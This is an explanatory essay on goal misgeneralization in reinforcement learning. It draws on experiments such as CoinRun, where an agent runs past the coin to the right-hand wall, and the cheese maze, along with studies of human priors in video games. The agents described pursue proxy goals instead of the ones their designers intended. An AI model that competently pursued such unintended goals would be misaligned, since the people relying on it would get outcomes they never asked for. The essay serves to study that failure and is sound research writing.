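# Do human-like inductive biases make agents generalize the way people intended?

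## Inductive biases, intended goals, and fewer errors versus different errors

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its training data equally well. Every learner needs some, because infinitely many rules can fit the same finite set of examples and differ on new cases. People bring many such biases to a new situation. They expect solid things to block movement and keys to open doors, and they can usually guess from a few examples what another person wants. Artificial agents that learn by trial and error start without most of these biases, and they sometimes end up pursuing goals nobody intended. One proposed remedy is to give them more human-like biases, which might make them pursue the goals their designers had in mind or might only change which mistakes they make.

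### Why many goals fit the same reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives an observation and a numerical reward after each action it takes in an environment. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) defines the agent's policy as a probability distribution over actions given everything the agent has observed so far. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward, but nobody tells the agent what the reward is for.

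The intended goal is what the designer wanted the agent to pursue, including in situations absent from training. A proxy goal is a different goal that earned the same or nearly the same reward during training. For example, suppose an agent in a video game runs past obstacles from left to right and gets its reward for touching a coin, which is always at the right-hand end during training. "Seek the coin" and "go right" both earn full reward on every training level. The agent can use the end of the level as a shortcut, a cue that predicts the correct action in training but isn't what makes it correct. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those the agent meets later. Moving the coin is one such shift, and it can make the two goals require different actions.

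*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a less contrived case. An agent in a small grid world gets reward for collecting apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present, so "always prefer shields" did about as well as "prefer shields while there are monsters". In episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after it had destroyed the monsters. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a blog post that grew out of a summer-school discussion, adds another goal that might fit the short episodes: collect exactly five shields, then apples. Training did contain the information needed to find the intended goal, since the agent got reward for the apples it ate and never for a shield, but ignoring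 this reduced its reward very little.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong thing

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent that had correct feedback in training stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal.

Shah and colleagues produced both kinds of failure in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, and an expert bot that knew the order accompanied it during training. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near one edge of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, even though its observations included its own past reward. It scored much worse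 than an agent moving at random would have.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn the distinction into a formal test. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the record of what the agent met and did. One can try to explain $\tau$ in two ways. Either it came from an "agent" that was pursuing some reward function $R$, or it came from a "device", a policy $d$ that nobody optimized for anything. Averaging over all candidate reward functions and all candidate devices, each weighted by a prior $\eta$, gives two probabilities:

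$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories there. The researchers computed both quantities in a small grid world. A policy that walked reliably to the square where the goal used to be was several million times more likely under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. A policy that had memorized one route, and got stuck when it started somewhere else, was classified as a device, with a 7% probability of being an agent.

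Outside such toy worlds, the test is hard to run. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is hard to specify and that the calculations soon become intractable. In their larger experiments, they do as most researchers do and name a plausible proxy, then check that the agent behaves as if it were pursuing it. Shah and colleagues offer a looser definition that works for any learning system, but they add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it there. If it isn't, they count the case as a capability failure. Their definition does not require an inner representation of a goal or anything like a desire. It also excludes specification gaming, where the designer's reward was wrong.

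Langosco and colleagues say an agent can learn the wrong goal only if training is varied enough to produce robust skills and some proxy correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. Almost every realistic task meets both conditions, so they conclude that the outcome "depends mostly on" whether the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm lead it to learn such a proxy. They expect agents to learn proxies that use simpler features or yield reward more often than the intended goal. The summer-school post argues that training favors simpler goals because they fix fewer of the network's parameters, so more settings of the network implement them. The post reports no experiment, and a commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more. Shah and colleagues also list chance effects, such as the network's random starting weights,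 as an influence on which goal an agent learns, and they acknowledge that the concept of goal misgeneralization does not by itself predict that goal.

The "mostly" holds only while the training data stay ambiguous, and a small calculation makes this easier to see.

### The coin, according to Bayes

A prior is an expectation held before any experience of the task, whether innate, learned earlier or built in. It is one source of inductive bias. The numbers that follow are invented.

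Suppose a learner starts out 80% confident that the reward is for going right and 20% confident that it is for reaching the coin, and plays 10,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the evidence than the other did. Both hypotheses predict each level equally well, so each level multiplies the odds by 1, and after 10,000 levels they are still 4 to 1 for going right. A learner that started out 90% confident in the coin would also still be 90% confident. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) state the general result in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*: if a function either fits the training data or does not, all the variation in posterior probability among the functions that fit comes from the prior.

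Now suppose that in a single level the coin is halfway along, and the reward arrives at the coin. If, allowing for some noise, this observation has a probability of 98% under the coin hypothesis and 2% under the go-right hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 49. The first learner's odds move from 4 to 1 against the coin hypothesis to 49 to 4 in favour, or about 92%. The second learner's probability rises to 99.8%, so the two learners, who disagreed badly before this level, now hardly differ. Even a learner that started at a million to one against the coin hypothesis would need only four such levels to favour it.

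Even if a handful of good levels can teach an agent the intended goal, human-like biases are still useful because someone has to think of those levels. A designer who notices that "go right" fits the data can move the coin, but the agent's prior has to resolve all the distinctions that nobody noticed.

### How far reinforcement learning resembles this

The analogy has some experimental support, though from classification rather than reinforcement learning. Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks per setting and counted how often training produced each function. The frequencies closely matched the Bayesian probabilities, with smaller deviations that depended on details such as batch size. But classification supplies the correct answer with every example, whereas a reinforcement learner produces its own data, so its existing tendencies determine what it gets to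 learn about.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* still applies this picture to reinforcement learning. In that essay, several very different motivations (such as wanting the reward itself, or a patchwork of narrower habits) can all earn top reward in the same training, and which one results depends on both selection and a prior. This seems right as a general picture, but the arithmetic for reinforcement learning differs in at least four ways.

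The first departure is that reinforcement learning does not leave ties alone. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyse a mixture of fixed policies with weights $w_i$ and expected rewards $r_i$. Each weight is a softmax of an underlying score $\eta_i$, and gradient ascent on the average reward $\bar R$ moves the scores at the rate

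$$\dot\eta_i = w_i\,(r_i-\bar R).$$

Two policies that both earn the maximum have the same bracketed term, but the likelier one has the larger $w_i$ and so gets the larger update. The ratio between them keeps growing as long as some worse policy is still in the mixture. For example, suppose the initial weights are 90% for a policy that fails and earns nothing, 8% for "go right" and 2% for "seek the coin", and the last two earn 1 each. Under the equation, the ratio of "go right" to "seek the coin" rises from 4 to 1 to about 88 to 1 by the time the mixture succeeds on 99% of levels, whereas Bayesian updating would leave it at 4 to 1.

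Luck can also affect which behavior an agent learns. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning shapes the outcome, simulated this in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. The runs started with two equally good actions at equal probability, but ended with different action probabilities because training reinforced whichever action the agent happened to sample early, which made the agent sample it more. Geodesic warns that these toy models do not prove that large language models behave this way.

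The order of training can also affect how agents generalize, whereas a Bayesian with a fixed prior reaches the same conclusion whatever order the evidence comes in. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek one object and then, in many cases, a second one. Values from the first stage persisted after the second, and when the two objects shared a feature, swapping the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences. The importance of order is easy to overstate, though, since a variant of their predictive model that ignored it did nearly as well as the full one.

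The last departure matters most for the coin, because it means that a few separating levels may not determine which goal the agent learns. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does clearly worse on the true goal there. They prove that if the share of such levels in training is no larger than the shortfall from perfect reward that training tolerates, then some policy passes as good enough in training and still pursues the proxy afterwards. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the coin is displaced on one level in 200, ignoring the coin lowers the average return by at most 0.005. The Bayesian learner would have seen 50 such levels in its 10,000 and be certain of the goal. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and whether training finds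 it depends, again, on the inductive bias.

A proxy also does not have to match the intended goal everywhere. In simulations from *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that never entered the reward calculation became more common whenever it correlated with the quality of the actions used to calculate the reward.

### Priors about objects, physics and meaning

People bring several kinds of expectations to a new task, and not all of them bear on goals in the same way. Object priors are expectations that the world is made of bounded things that persist and move as wholes. Physics priors are expectations about how those things behave, such as that they fall or block the way. Developmental psychologists use the term core knowledge for the early-developing human understanding of objects, space, number and agents, which includes object priors and some physics priors. A semantic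 prior is an expectation based on what a thing or word usually means, such as that keys open doors. A related concept is the affordance, an action that a thing's appearance suggests, such as climbing a ladder.

An object prior makes the coin available as a candidate goal, which helps an agent that otherwise sees only pixels, but it gives no reason to think the coin is the point of the game. Physics priors mostly help the agent reach whatever goal it has. Of the three, only the semantic prior, that coins in games are meant to be collected, bears directly on what the designer wanted. An agent with excellent object and physics priors could move through the game more skillfully and still run past the coin.

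Agents can get these priors in three ways. Designers can build them in, for instance with an object-centric agent, which receives a list of objects and their properties instead of raw pixels. They can reuse a pretrained representation, an internal encoding of images or text that a network learned from large general data. Or the agent can learn the priors from human descriptions, by training to predict how people would describe its task. An agent can also use verbal instructions while acting, through a language-conditioned policy, a rule for choosing actions that takes an instruction as one of its inputs.

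Hessel and colleagues measured a drawback of built-in biases, although the biases they studied were engineering conveniences and not particularly human ones. Agents for Atari video games often clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which makes learning more stable. But if all the rewards in a game are larger than 1, clipping changes the agent's goal from maximizing its score to maximizing how often it scores. Hessel and colleagues replaced clipping and several similar devices with components that adapt during training, then tested both versions, without retuning, on 28 tasks of continuous motor control. The adaptive version, which had fewer built-in assumptions, did much better.

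### Three questions, and a break-even point

Whether a human-like bias has helped an agent towards its intended goal comes down to three questions.

1. Does the bias favour the intended goal over the proxies that fit the same training?
2. What happens where the world, or the designer's wish, departs from the bias?
3. Are the remaining errors easier for people to foresee?

A semantic prior about keys does well on the first question in a game where keys open doors. The second question concerns games where keys are poisonous or the designer wants them left alone. Researchers have tested the third question too little. The closest work is Brown and Young's predictive model, which has 57 adjustable parameters shared across 298 agents. Fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. Behaviour in unfamiliar situations can therefore be regular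 enough to forecast from the training history, but this doesn't show that a person could look at an agent and know where it will go wrong.

The difference between fewer errors and different errors is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent without the prior goes wrong in 40% of situations of every kind. With the prior it goes wrong in 10% of the situations that the prior fits and 60% of those it does not. If the prior fits a share $f$ of all situations, the new error rate is

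$$0.10f+0.60(1-f)=0.60-0.50f,$$

which is below 0.40 only if $f$ is above 0.40. At $f=0.8$ the prior halves the errors. At $f=0.3$ it raises them to 45%.

At the break-even point, both agents make 40 errors in 100 situations, but the prior raises the number that fall in situations it does not fit from 24 to 36. Some errors are also worse than others, as the agent that faithfully followed the wrong bot showed. If the agent with the prior now heads competently for the wrong thing where it used to fumble, and each such error is twice as bad as any other, the prior helps only when it fits more than about 73% of situations. That share, $f$, should be measured on the situations the agent meets after training. Almost any human-like prior will look good on a test set full of ordinary keys and doors, because $f$ is close to 1 there.

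## Human players when familiar cues are removed from a game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a game with an ordinary key and door and timed how long people took to finish it. They then altered the game so that one familiar cue after another stopped being useful. The underlying structure, the reward and the shortest route stayed the same, so the slowdown in each version roughly measures how much the missing cue had helped.

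### The game and its altered versions

The player uses the arrow keys to move a small figure across platforms and up ladders while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. The only reward comes at the end, for reaching the door after picking up the key. Touching the creature, jumping on the spikes or falling below the lowest platform resets the game. Dubey and colleagues wanted the game to resemble *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that had proved very hard for reinforcement learning agents because it requires so much exploration.

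For each version they recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and nobody took part twice. Players got a dollar for finishing and had at most 30 minutes. The researchers told them to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, and told them nothing about goals or rewards. (The word "finish" does give something away, since it implies that the game has an end to reach.)

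The averages were as follows. The second column matters because two of the versions started from a game that already lacked some other cue.

| Version | Altered from | Minutes | Deaths | Distinct game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Meanings masked | Original | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meanings reversed | Original | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Objects hidden among decoys | Meanings masked | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
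| Affordances masked | Original | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Visual similarity removed | Affordances masked | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Ladder control changed | Original | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| All object cues removed | Original | about 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |
| Gravity rotated | Original | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| Arrow keys reversed | Original | about 3 | more than original | more than original |

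The researchers masked meanings by replacing the objects with blocks of plain colour. They reversed meanings by drawing the creature and the spikes as coins and ice cream, the ladder as fire, and the key and door as spikes and enemies. The decoy version has a coloured block on every space along the platforms, and most of the blocks do nothing.

In the version without affordances, the key and the door look normal, but the empty space is textured much like the platforms and ladders, so players can't easily see where to walk or climb. Players of this version tended to lose time at first, learn what a platform looked like, and then move quickly. When every platform and ladder had a different appearance, players could not apply what they learned about one to the next, and they were still slow near the top. The altered ladder looks like any other, but to climb it the player has to press the up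 key and then alternate between left and right.

When every object cue was removed, so many people gave up that the researchers raised the pay to $2.25, and many who finished said they did so only by memorizing the game. The 20-minute figure therefore probably understates how hard this version was. The researchers also made a version with reversed gravity and shuffled keys, which they could barely finish even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times.

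### Working out the goal and getting there

Finishing time depends both on how quickly players work out what to do and on how quickly they manage to do it. The order in which they reached the key and the door helps to separate the two. Nearly everyone reached the key first in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did when meanings were masked. Players of the masked version also spent a larger share of their total time getting from the key to the door, which makes sense if they had picked up the key without knowing what it was.

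The other 78 players knew they had to finish and were trying things out, so they did not seem to be pursuing a proxy goal. Their problem was milder than that of an agent that runs straight past a coin, and it went away once they found the combination that worked.

The version with masked affordances took about as long (4.7 minutes against 4.3, not a significant difference), but presumably for a different reason. Its players could see a key and a door and only had trouble finding a way to them. Players who don't know the goal can therefore be as slow as players who know it but can't find the route, and finishing times alone would not distinguish them. The changes to the ladder, gravity and the arrow keys also made it harder to get around but left the key and door easy to recognize.

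Reversing the meanings of objects comes closest to giving players a wrong goal. Players of this version took 1.8 minutes longer than those who saw plain blocks, and died more often than players of the original game. The natural explanation is that they went for the coins, which were deadly, and avoided the spikes, which were really the key. But Dubey and colleagues do not report which objects these players approached first, so this is an inference from times and deaths.

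Every version is also limited in what it can show about goals, because each person played only one and everyone who finished had satisfied the same condition, whatever they believed on the way. No one had to apply what they had learned to a new level where, say, the door opened without the key. The experiment measures what people expect before they have any feedback, but not which goal they would learn from ambiguous feedback, which is the problem with the coin.

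Later studies have extended this work more than they have repeated it. For *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), 20 people played each of 90 games in which every object was a plain block. The researchers shuffled the colours between players, in case red suggested danger. Hiding what objects represent had become a way to study how people learn without help from the pictures.

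Theory-based reinforcement learning gives an agent a model of the game made of objects and their relations. In *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning*, Pouncy and Gershman (2022) found that people have stronger biases than this, including semantic ones about what the theory of a game is likely to contain, and that an agent with these biases built in learned more like a person. But an agent that learns like a person can still pursue the wrong goal in a game that people misread.

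### Is the ranking of priors right?

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors matter more than specific knowledge. They rank the expectation that visibly distinct things are worth visiting first, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike, and then meanings and affordances. They rank knowledge of how to interact with particular objects last, reasoning that people have to recognize an object before they can use it.

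The trouble is the second column of the table. The decoy game lacks meanings as well as visible objects, and the game without similarity also lacks affordances, so the two priors at the top of the ranking are the two that the researchers tested on players who were already struggling. One can try to correct for this by comparing each version with the one it came from:

| Cue removed | Minutes added | Time multiplied by |
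|---|---|---|
| Visible objects | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Visual similarity | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Meanings | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Affordances | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Objects still matter most when the losses are compared by subtraction, but the other three cues are close together. When the losses are compared by division, affordances and meanings matter most. The right calculation depends on whether the losses add up or compound. With all four cues removed, players should take 13.5 minutes if the losses add up and about 32 if they compound. They actually took about 20, though the 30-minute limit and the dropouts probably lowered that figure. The data clearly show that each cue helps people, but not which one helps most.

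Dubey and colleagues also say that their ranking matches the order in which infants acquire the same knowledge. On their reading of the developmental literature, infants have a primitive notion of objects by two months, group things by similarity at three to five months, rapidly recognize individual objects at 18 to 24 months, and can tell a walkable step from a cliff at about 18 months. If the match were real, it might suggest an order in which to build priors into agents.

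The ranking of the four priors has weaker support than it appears to, even before it is compared with the ages at which children acquire them. Hiding objects and removing similarity slowed players by almost the same amount, though hiding objects caused more deaths. The effects of masking meanings and masking affordances did not differ significantly. At most, the times support ranking one pair of priors above the other, and a random ordering of the four would put the same pair on top one time in six.

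Newer evidence also shows that some category structure is present as early as the primitive notion of objects that was supposed to precede it. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of awake babies while they looked at pictures of things from 12 categories. In 101 two-month-olds, activity in the higher visual areas on the underside of the brain already grouped the pictures by category, even after the researchers controlled for size, elongation, colour and compactness. It also separated animate from inanimate things, weakly at two months and much more strongly at nine. Infants' looking behaviour does not show sensitivity to that distinction until about ten months.

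A brain can group pictures of the same kind of thing without knowing what the thing is for. Signs of word meaning come later, but still well before 18 months. Several studies have found that six-month-olds understand a few words for foods and body parts. That result is not settled either, since the infants in *Word knowledge in six- to nine-month-old Norwegian infants* showed no such understanding without additional cues from word frequency.

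The claim about cliffs is the easiest to correct, because one of the researchers behind the original finding has since explained it. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) reports that 12-month-olds who had crawled for months refused risky drop-offs, as did experienced 18-month-old walkers. But 12-month-olds who had only just begun to walk went over the edge of a 90-centimetre drop on half the trials. The difference depended on experience with a way of moving, so infants don't learn affordances at a single age. What they learn also seems to be tied to how they move, since these new walkers had already crawled for months.

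This removes the main outside support for the ranking, and with it the case for building priors into agents in that order, but it doesn't cast doubt on the finishing times.

### The same changes for a learning agent

Redrawing a game might make it harder simply because there is more to look at. To test this, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions to a reinforcement learning agent. The agent has no prior knowledge of what a key is, so it should slow down only if the pictures themselves had become harder to process. It was curiosity-driven, meaning it also got an internal reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict. Without that reward, agents almost never reached the game's only reward, which came at the end.

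Masking meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to the agent, but removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. The researchers think this is because the agent's network was convolutional. Such a network applies the same filters to every part of the image, so it is built to treat similar-looking patches alike. If so, the agent had one of the human priors, and the experiment exposed it as it had in people. The control then cannot fully separate the loss of a prior from added visual difficulty in that version of the game. Dubey and colleagues were less careful in the abstract of a workshop version of the paper, where they wrote that the agent's performance "does not change".

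The control has weaknesses. The full game was too hard for the agent, so Dubey and colleagues had it play a much smaller one adapted from an existing game, MonsterKong. The averages also cover only five training runs per version, all of them successful. They would therefore miss any increase in failed runs caused by masking the objects, and five runs are too few to rule out a moderate slowdown. Still, people took more than twice as long when the objects' meanings were hidden, and if visual clutter alone had caused a slowdown that large, it would probably have shown up in the agent too.

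In an earlier comparison on a small game, 40 people finished in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. After the researchers changed the textures, another 40 people needed about two minutes and 6,500 presses. The agent took about 4 million actions with either set of textures. It had to come across the princess by exploring, whereas people could guess at a glance that she was the goal.

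### The princess and the hidden rewards

The same guess can lower a player's score. Dubey and colleagues made a very simple game with a robot, a princess and several rewards hidden in what looks like empty space. Thirty people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that pressed keys at random came across hidden rewards on its way and earned almost four times as much.

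The researchers present this as a disadvantage of strong priors, and by score it plainly is, although the random agent understood neither the picture nor the scoring. The players also fit the pattern of goal misgeneralization fairly well, because they competently pursued something other than what the game scored. It is less clear that they misunderstood anything. A designer who puts a princess in plain view and gives no sign of any other goal is usually telling the player to reach her. If these players had the main experiment's instructions to finish as quickly as possible, they were also doing what they had been asked to do when they went straight to her.

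If someone had instead asked the players to score as many points as possible, whether they should have searched would depend on how often games like this one hide rewards. With invented numbers, if the princess is worth 1, the hidden rewards add 3, and the time and risk of searching subtract 0.1, then searching first is better if more than about one such game in 30 hides rewards. People who have played many video games might well put the chance higher than that, so going straight to the princess would look like a mistake under those instructions. Whether that behaviour is right therefore depends on the intended goal, even though the screen looks the same in both cases.

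This game is unforgiving because acting on the guess ends it. In the main game, a player who tries the door without the key finds that nothing happens and has to think again, but a player who reaches the princess here gets no sign that anything else was available. A few informative levels can overturn even a very confident prior, but not if the prior keeps the learner from seeing any.

People explore widely even when a game gives them no goal. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) let adults and children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without giving them an objective or showing them a score. Adults took over 2,700 actions on average and children over 1,300. The researchers measured how much of the map people covered and how many of the game's possible achievements they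 reached, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe from it and then mining coal.

In Crafter, random agents, which had done well in the princess game, came last on almost every measure. Adults outscored agents trained for a million steps on curiosity-like rewards on every measure. Only agents rewarded directly for achievements matched the adults, and only on the average number of achievements per life. Much of the difference from the princess game comes from Crafter's design. One discovery is often needed for the next, and dying wipes out all progress, so acting at random achieves little. Expecting that wood can become a tool also helps. These results suggest that a visible goal can stop people from exploring further, but that their priors do not make them incurious in general.

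### When someone else chose the goal

A player who sees a princess guesses what the game's maker intended. Other experiments study that kind of guess more directly, and they show that a scene alone does little to determine the goal. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent goals for a game in which players launch a ball at bins, boxes, magnets and portals. Fewer than a hundred people came up with 394 goals for only five level layouts, each with a fuller and a sparser version.

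Many of the goals involve getting the ball into a bin. One player gave 10 points for landing the ball in the top bin, 5 for lifting it over the conveyor belts and minus 5 for hitting a portal. Another wanted the ball in a basket, with a bonus for breaking boxes. A newcomer with excellent semantic priors could guess the bin from looking at the level, but not details such as the penalty for hitting a portal. Because the researchers asked players to invent goals, they probably got more variety than ordinary game designers would produce, but the goals were real in the sense that the players wrote down the scoring and then played for it.

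Davidson and colleagues then had a computer model infer which goal a player had in mind from recordings of that player's shots. The model started by treating every candidate goal as equally likely, so only the recordings could favour one over another. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), people watched a human and a robot working as a team in a small grid world. As the team moved and the human gave instructions, they judged which of four coloured gems the team was after.

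Both set-ups give people a short list of possible goals, which is what players of the masked game most lacked, and then add evidence about somebody's behaviour. Neither gives people a reward that fits two goals equally well and later changes the situation so that the goals require different actions. That would be the human counterpart of moving the coin, and it would show whether people carry over the goal a designer meant.

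### What the biases did for the players

The semantic prior favoured the intended goal. In the masked game, players could still use their object and physics priors, since the blocks were visibly separate, blocks that looked alike behaved alike, and gravity still worked. But only 35% of players reached the key first. Players could not infer the game's goal from those priors, but they could from a picture of a key, because they and the person who drew it expected the same thing of keys.

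Where pictures depart from their usual meanings, the times allow a rough version of the break-even calculation with real numbers. Treat the masked game as the experience of a player with no usable semantic prior. If pictures mean what they usually mean in a share $f$ of games, and the opposite in the rest, a player who trusts them needs on average

$$1.8f+6.1(1-f)=6.1-4.3f$$

minutes. This is less than the 4.3 minutes of the masked game if $f$ is above about 42%. Counting deaths instead, the threshold is 25%. A wholesale swap of good and bad is also about as hostile as a game can be, and the thresholds would be lower for games that mislead players in only one respect. Trusting pictures is a good bet for people playing games that other people have made. But the calculation assumes that a misled player can recover, as the players of the reversed game did in about six minutes. The players who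 went to the princess had no chance to.

The mistakes were fairly easy for other people to foresee. Dubey and colleagues could set a trap with a princess because they knew what they would have done themselves, and the players fell for it. But when every object cue was removed, people's paths became almost random, and nobody could have predicted where a given player would go next. The researchers did not ask outsiders to predict the players' behavior beforehand, so any estimate of how well people can foresee such errors is a guess based on how well the trap worked.

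## An agent that runs past the coin, and ways to correct it

The coin example comes from an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates every level, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing one route. The agent starts at the left and sees only the pixels on the screen. It has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

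### What the agent learned instead

In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. The agent trained on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps and became good at reaching the end. The researchers then put the coin at random reachable places in new levels, without further training. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment in their paper *CoinRun* (2023), which shows their agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

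An agent that ignores the coin still collects many coins because it bumps into them on its way. In Armstrong's version, a crude policy that cycled through rightward moves and jumps got the coin in 55.5% of levels, and the trained agent got it in 59.1%. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from dying less often. Shah and colleagues also repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it probably collected coins by accident. In the original experiment, the agent missed somewhat fewer coins than a policy that could not see them would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced that agent's behavior.

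Seeking the end wall also fits the training levels, so the agent might have learned that goal instead of "go right". Langosco's team tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it reached it, which suggests that it was not seeking the wall. But the training method uses both an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies from the same reward, which the researchers attribute to different inductive biases. Correcting the critic would therefore not necessarily correct the agent's behaviour.

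### The cheese in the corner

A companion experiment used a maze with a mouse and a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent found the cheese more often as the region grew, but it kept using the location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

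Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents, which had been trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5×5 squares. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at some point. It reached the cheese in about 71% of them, went to the corner in others, and went to neither in a few.

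A statistical model that used three distances correctly predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps along the path. Cheese that was close on the screen seems to have attracted the agent even when the path to it was long.

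This is a problem for the idea that training first finds the goals that earn full reward and that inductive bias then picks one of them. "Go to the corner" did not earn full reward in this training, because the cheese was usually a few squares from the corner. But heading for the top right and taking any cheese that came close did earn full reward. The agent's behaviour looks a lot like this combined rule, although its lapses in some mazes suggest something messier. If that reading is right, the agent learned something that fitted its training, but not either of the simple goals a person would have written down.

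The agent could also locate the cheese. About halfway through its network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128, whose activity tracked the cheese's position. When they replaced this activity with activity recorded in another maze, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Editing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a spot the researchers chose. A better object prior would probably not have helped this agent much, since it could already locate the cheese but did not always go there.

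### A score from a model of captioned images

The words "collect the coin" distinguish the intended goal from "go right" if the agent can connect them with what is on the screen. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) tried to make this connection in *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards* using CLIP, a model that OpenAI pretrained on images and their captions. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a vector (a list of numbers). Training pushes the vectors for an image and its caption to point in the same direction. Because people wrote the captions, CLIP acquires something like a semantic prior about what a coin looks like.

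The method compares every screen $o_t$ with the instruction $x$. If $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ the text encoder, the score at time $t$ and the total still to come are

$$r_t=\frac{f(o_t)\cdot g(x)}{\lVert f(o_t)\rVert\,\lVert g(x)\rVert},\qquad R_t=\sum_{i=t}^{T} r_i .$$

The agent learns by imitating recordings of an expert player, and it receives $R_t$, the total score still to come, as an extra input. Suppose, for illustration, that the last three screens of a recording score 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. At the first of these screens $R_t$ is 0.75, and the policy learns what the expert did at that value. In a new level nobody knows the true total, so the agent starts from a high target that only a tenth of the recordings exceeded, and subtracts each screen's score as it plays. The score tends to rise as the agent gets closer to the coin, wherever the coin is, so the agent has an input that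 depends on the coin and not only on how far right it has come.

The comparison agent, InstructRL, takes the seemingly more direct approach of receiving the instruction itself as an input. But the instruction is the same at every step of every training level, so a policy can imitate the expert perfectly without using it. Some robot policies also fail to use their instructions.

Kim and colleagues tested agents on the altered CoinRun, the maze with the cheese, and a second maze that separates the target's colour from its shape. The recordings always had the coin at the right-hand end and the cheese in the corner, and the test levels moved them. Each score is an agent's success rate divided by that of an expert trained on the test levels. The agent guided by CLIP beat InstructRL on all three tasks. In another test, the target was a blue gem that neither agent had seen in training, placed at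 random and paired with a new instruction. InstructRL reached 64% of the expert's success rate, and the agent guided by CLIP reached 77%.

The researchers also compared variants of their method on the levels with moved coins, and these results show better than the headline comparison how much the prior contributed:

| Variant | Score relative to the expert |
|---|---|
| CLIP score as an input, with no training to predict it | 56% |
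| Encoders trained from scratch on the recordings | 62% |
| CLIP unchanged | 63% |
| CLIP fine-tuned to predict actions | 67% |
| CLIP fine-tuned to track progress | 70% |
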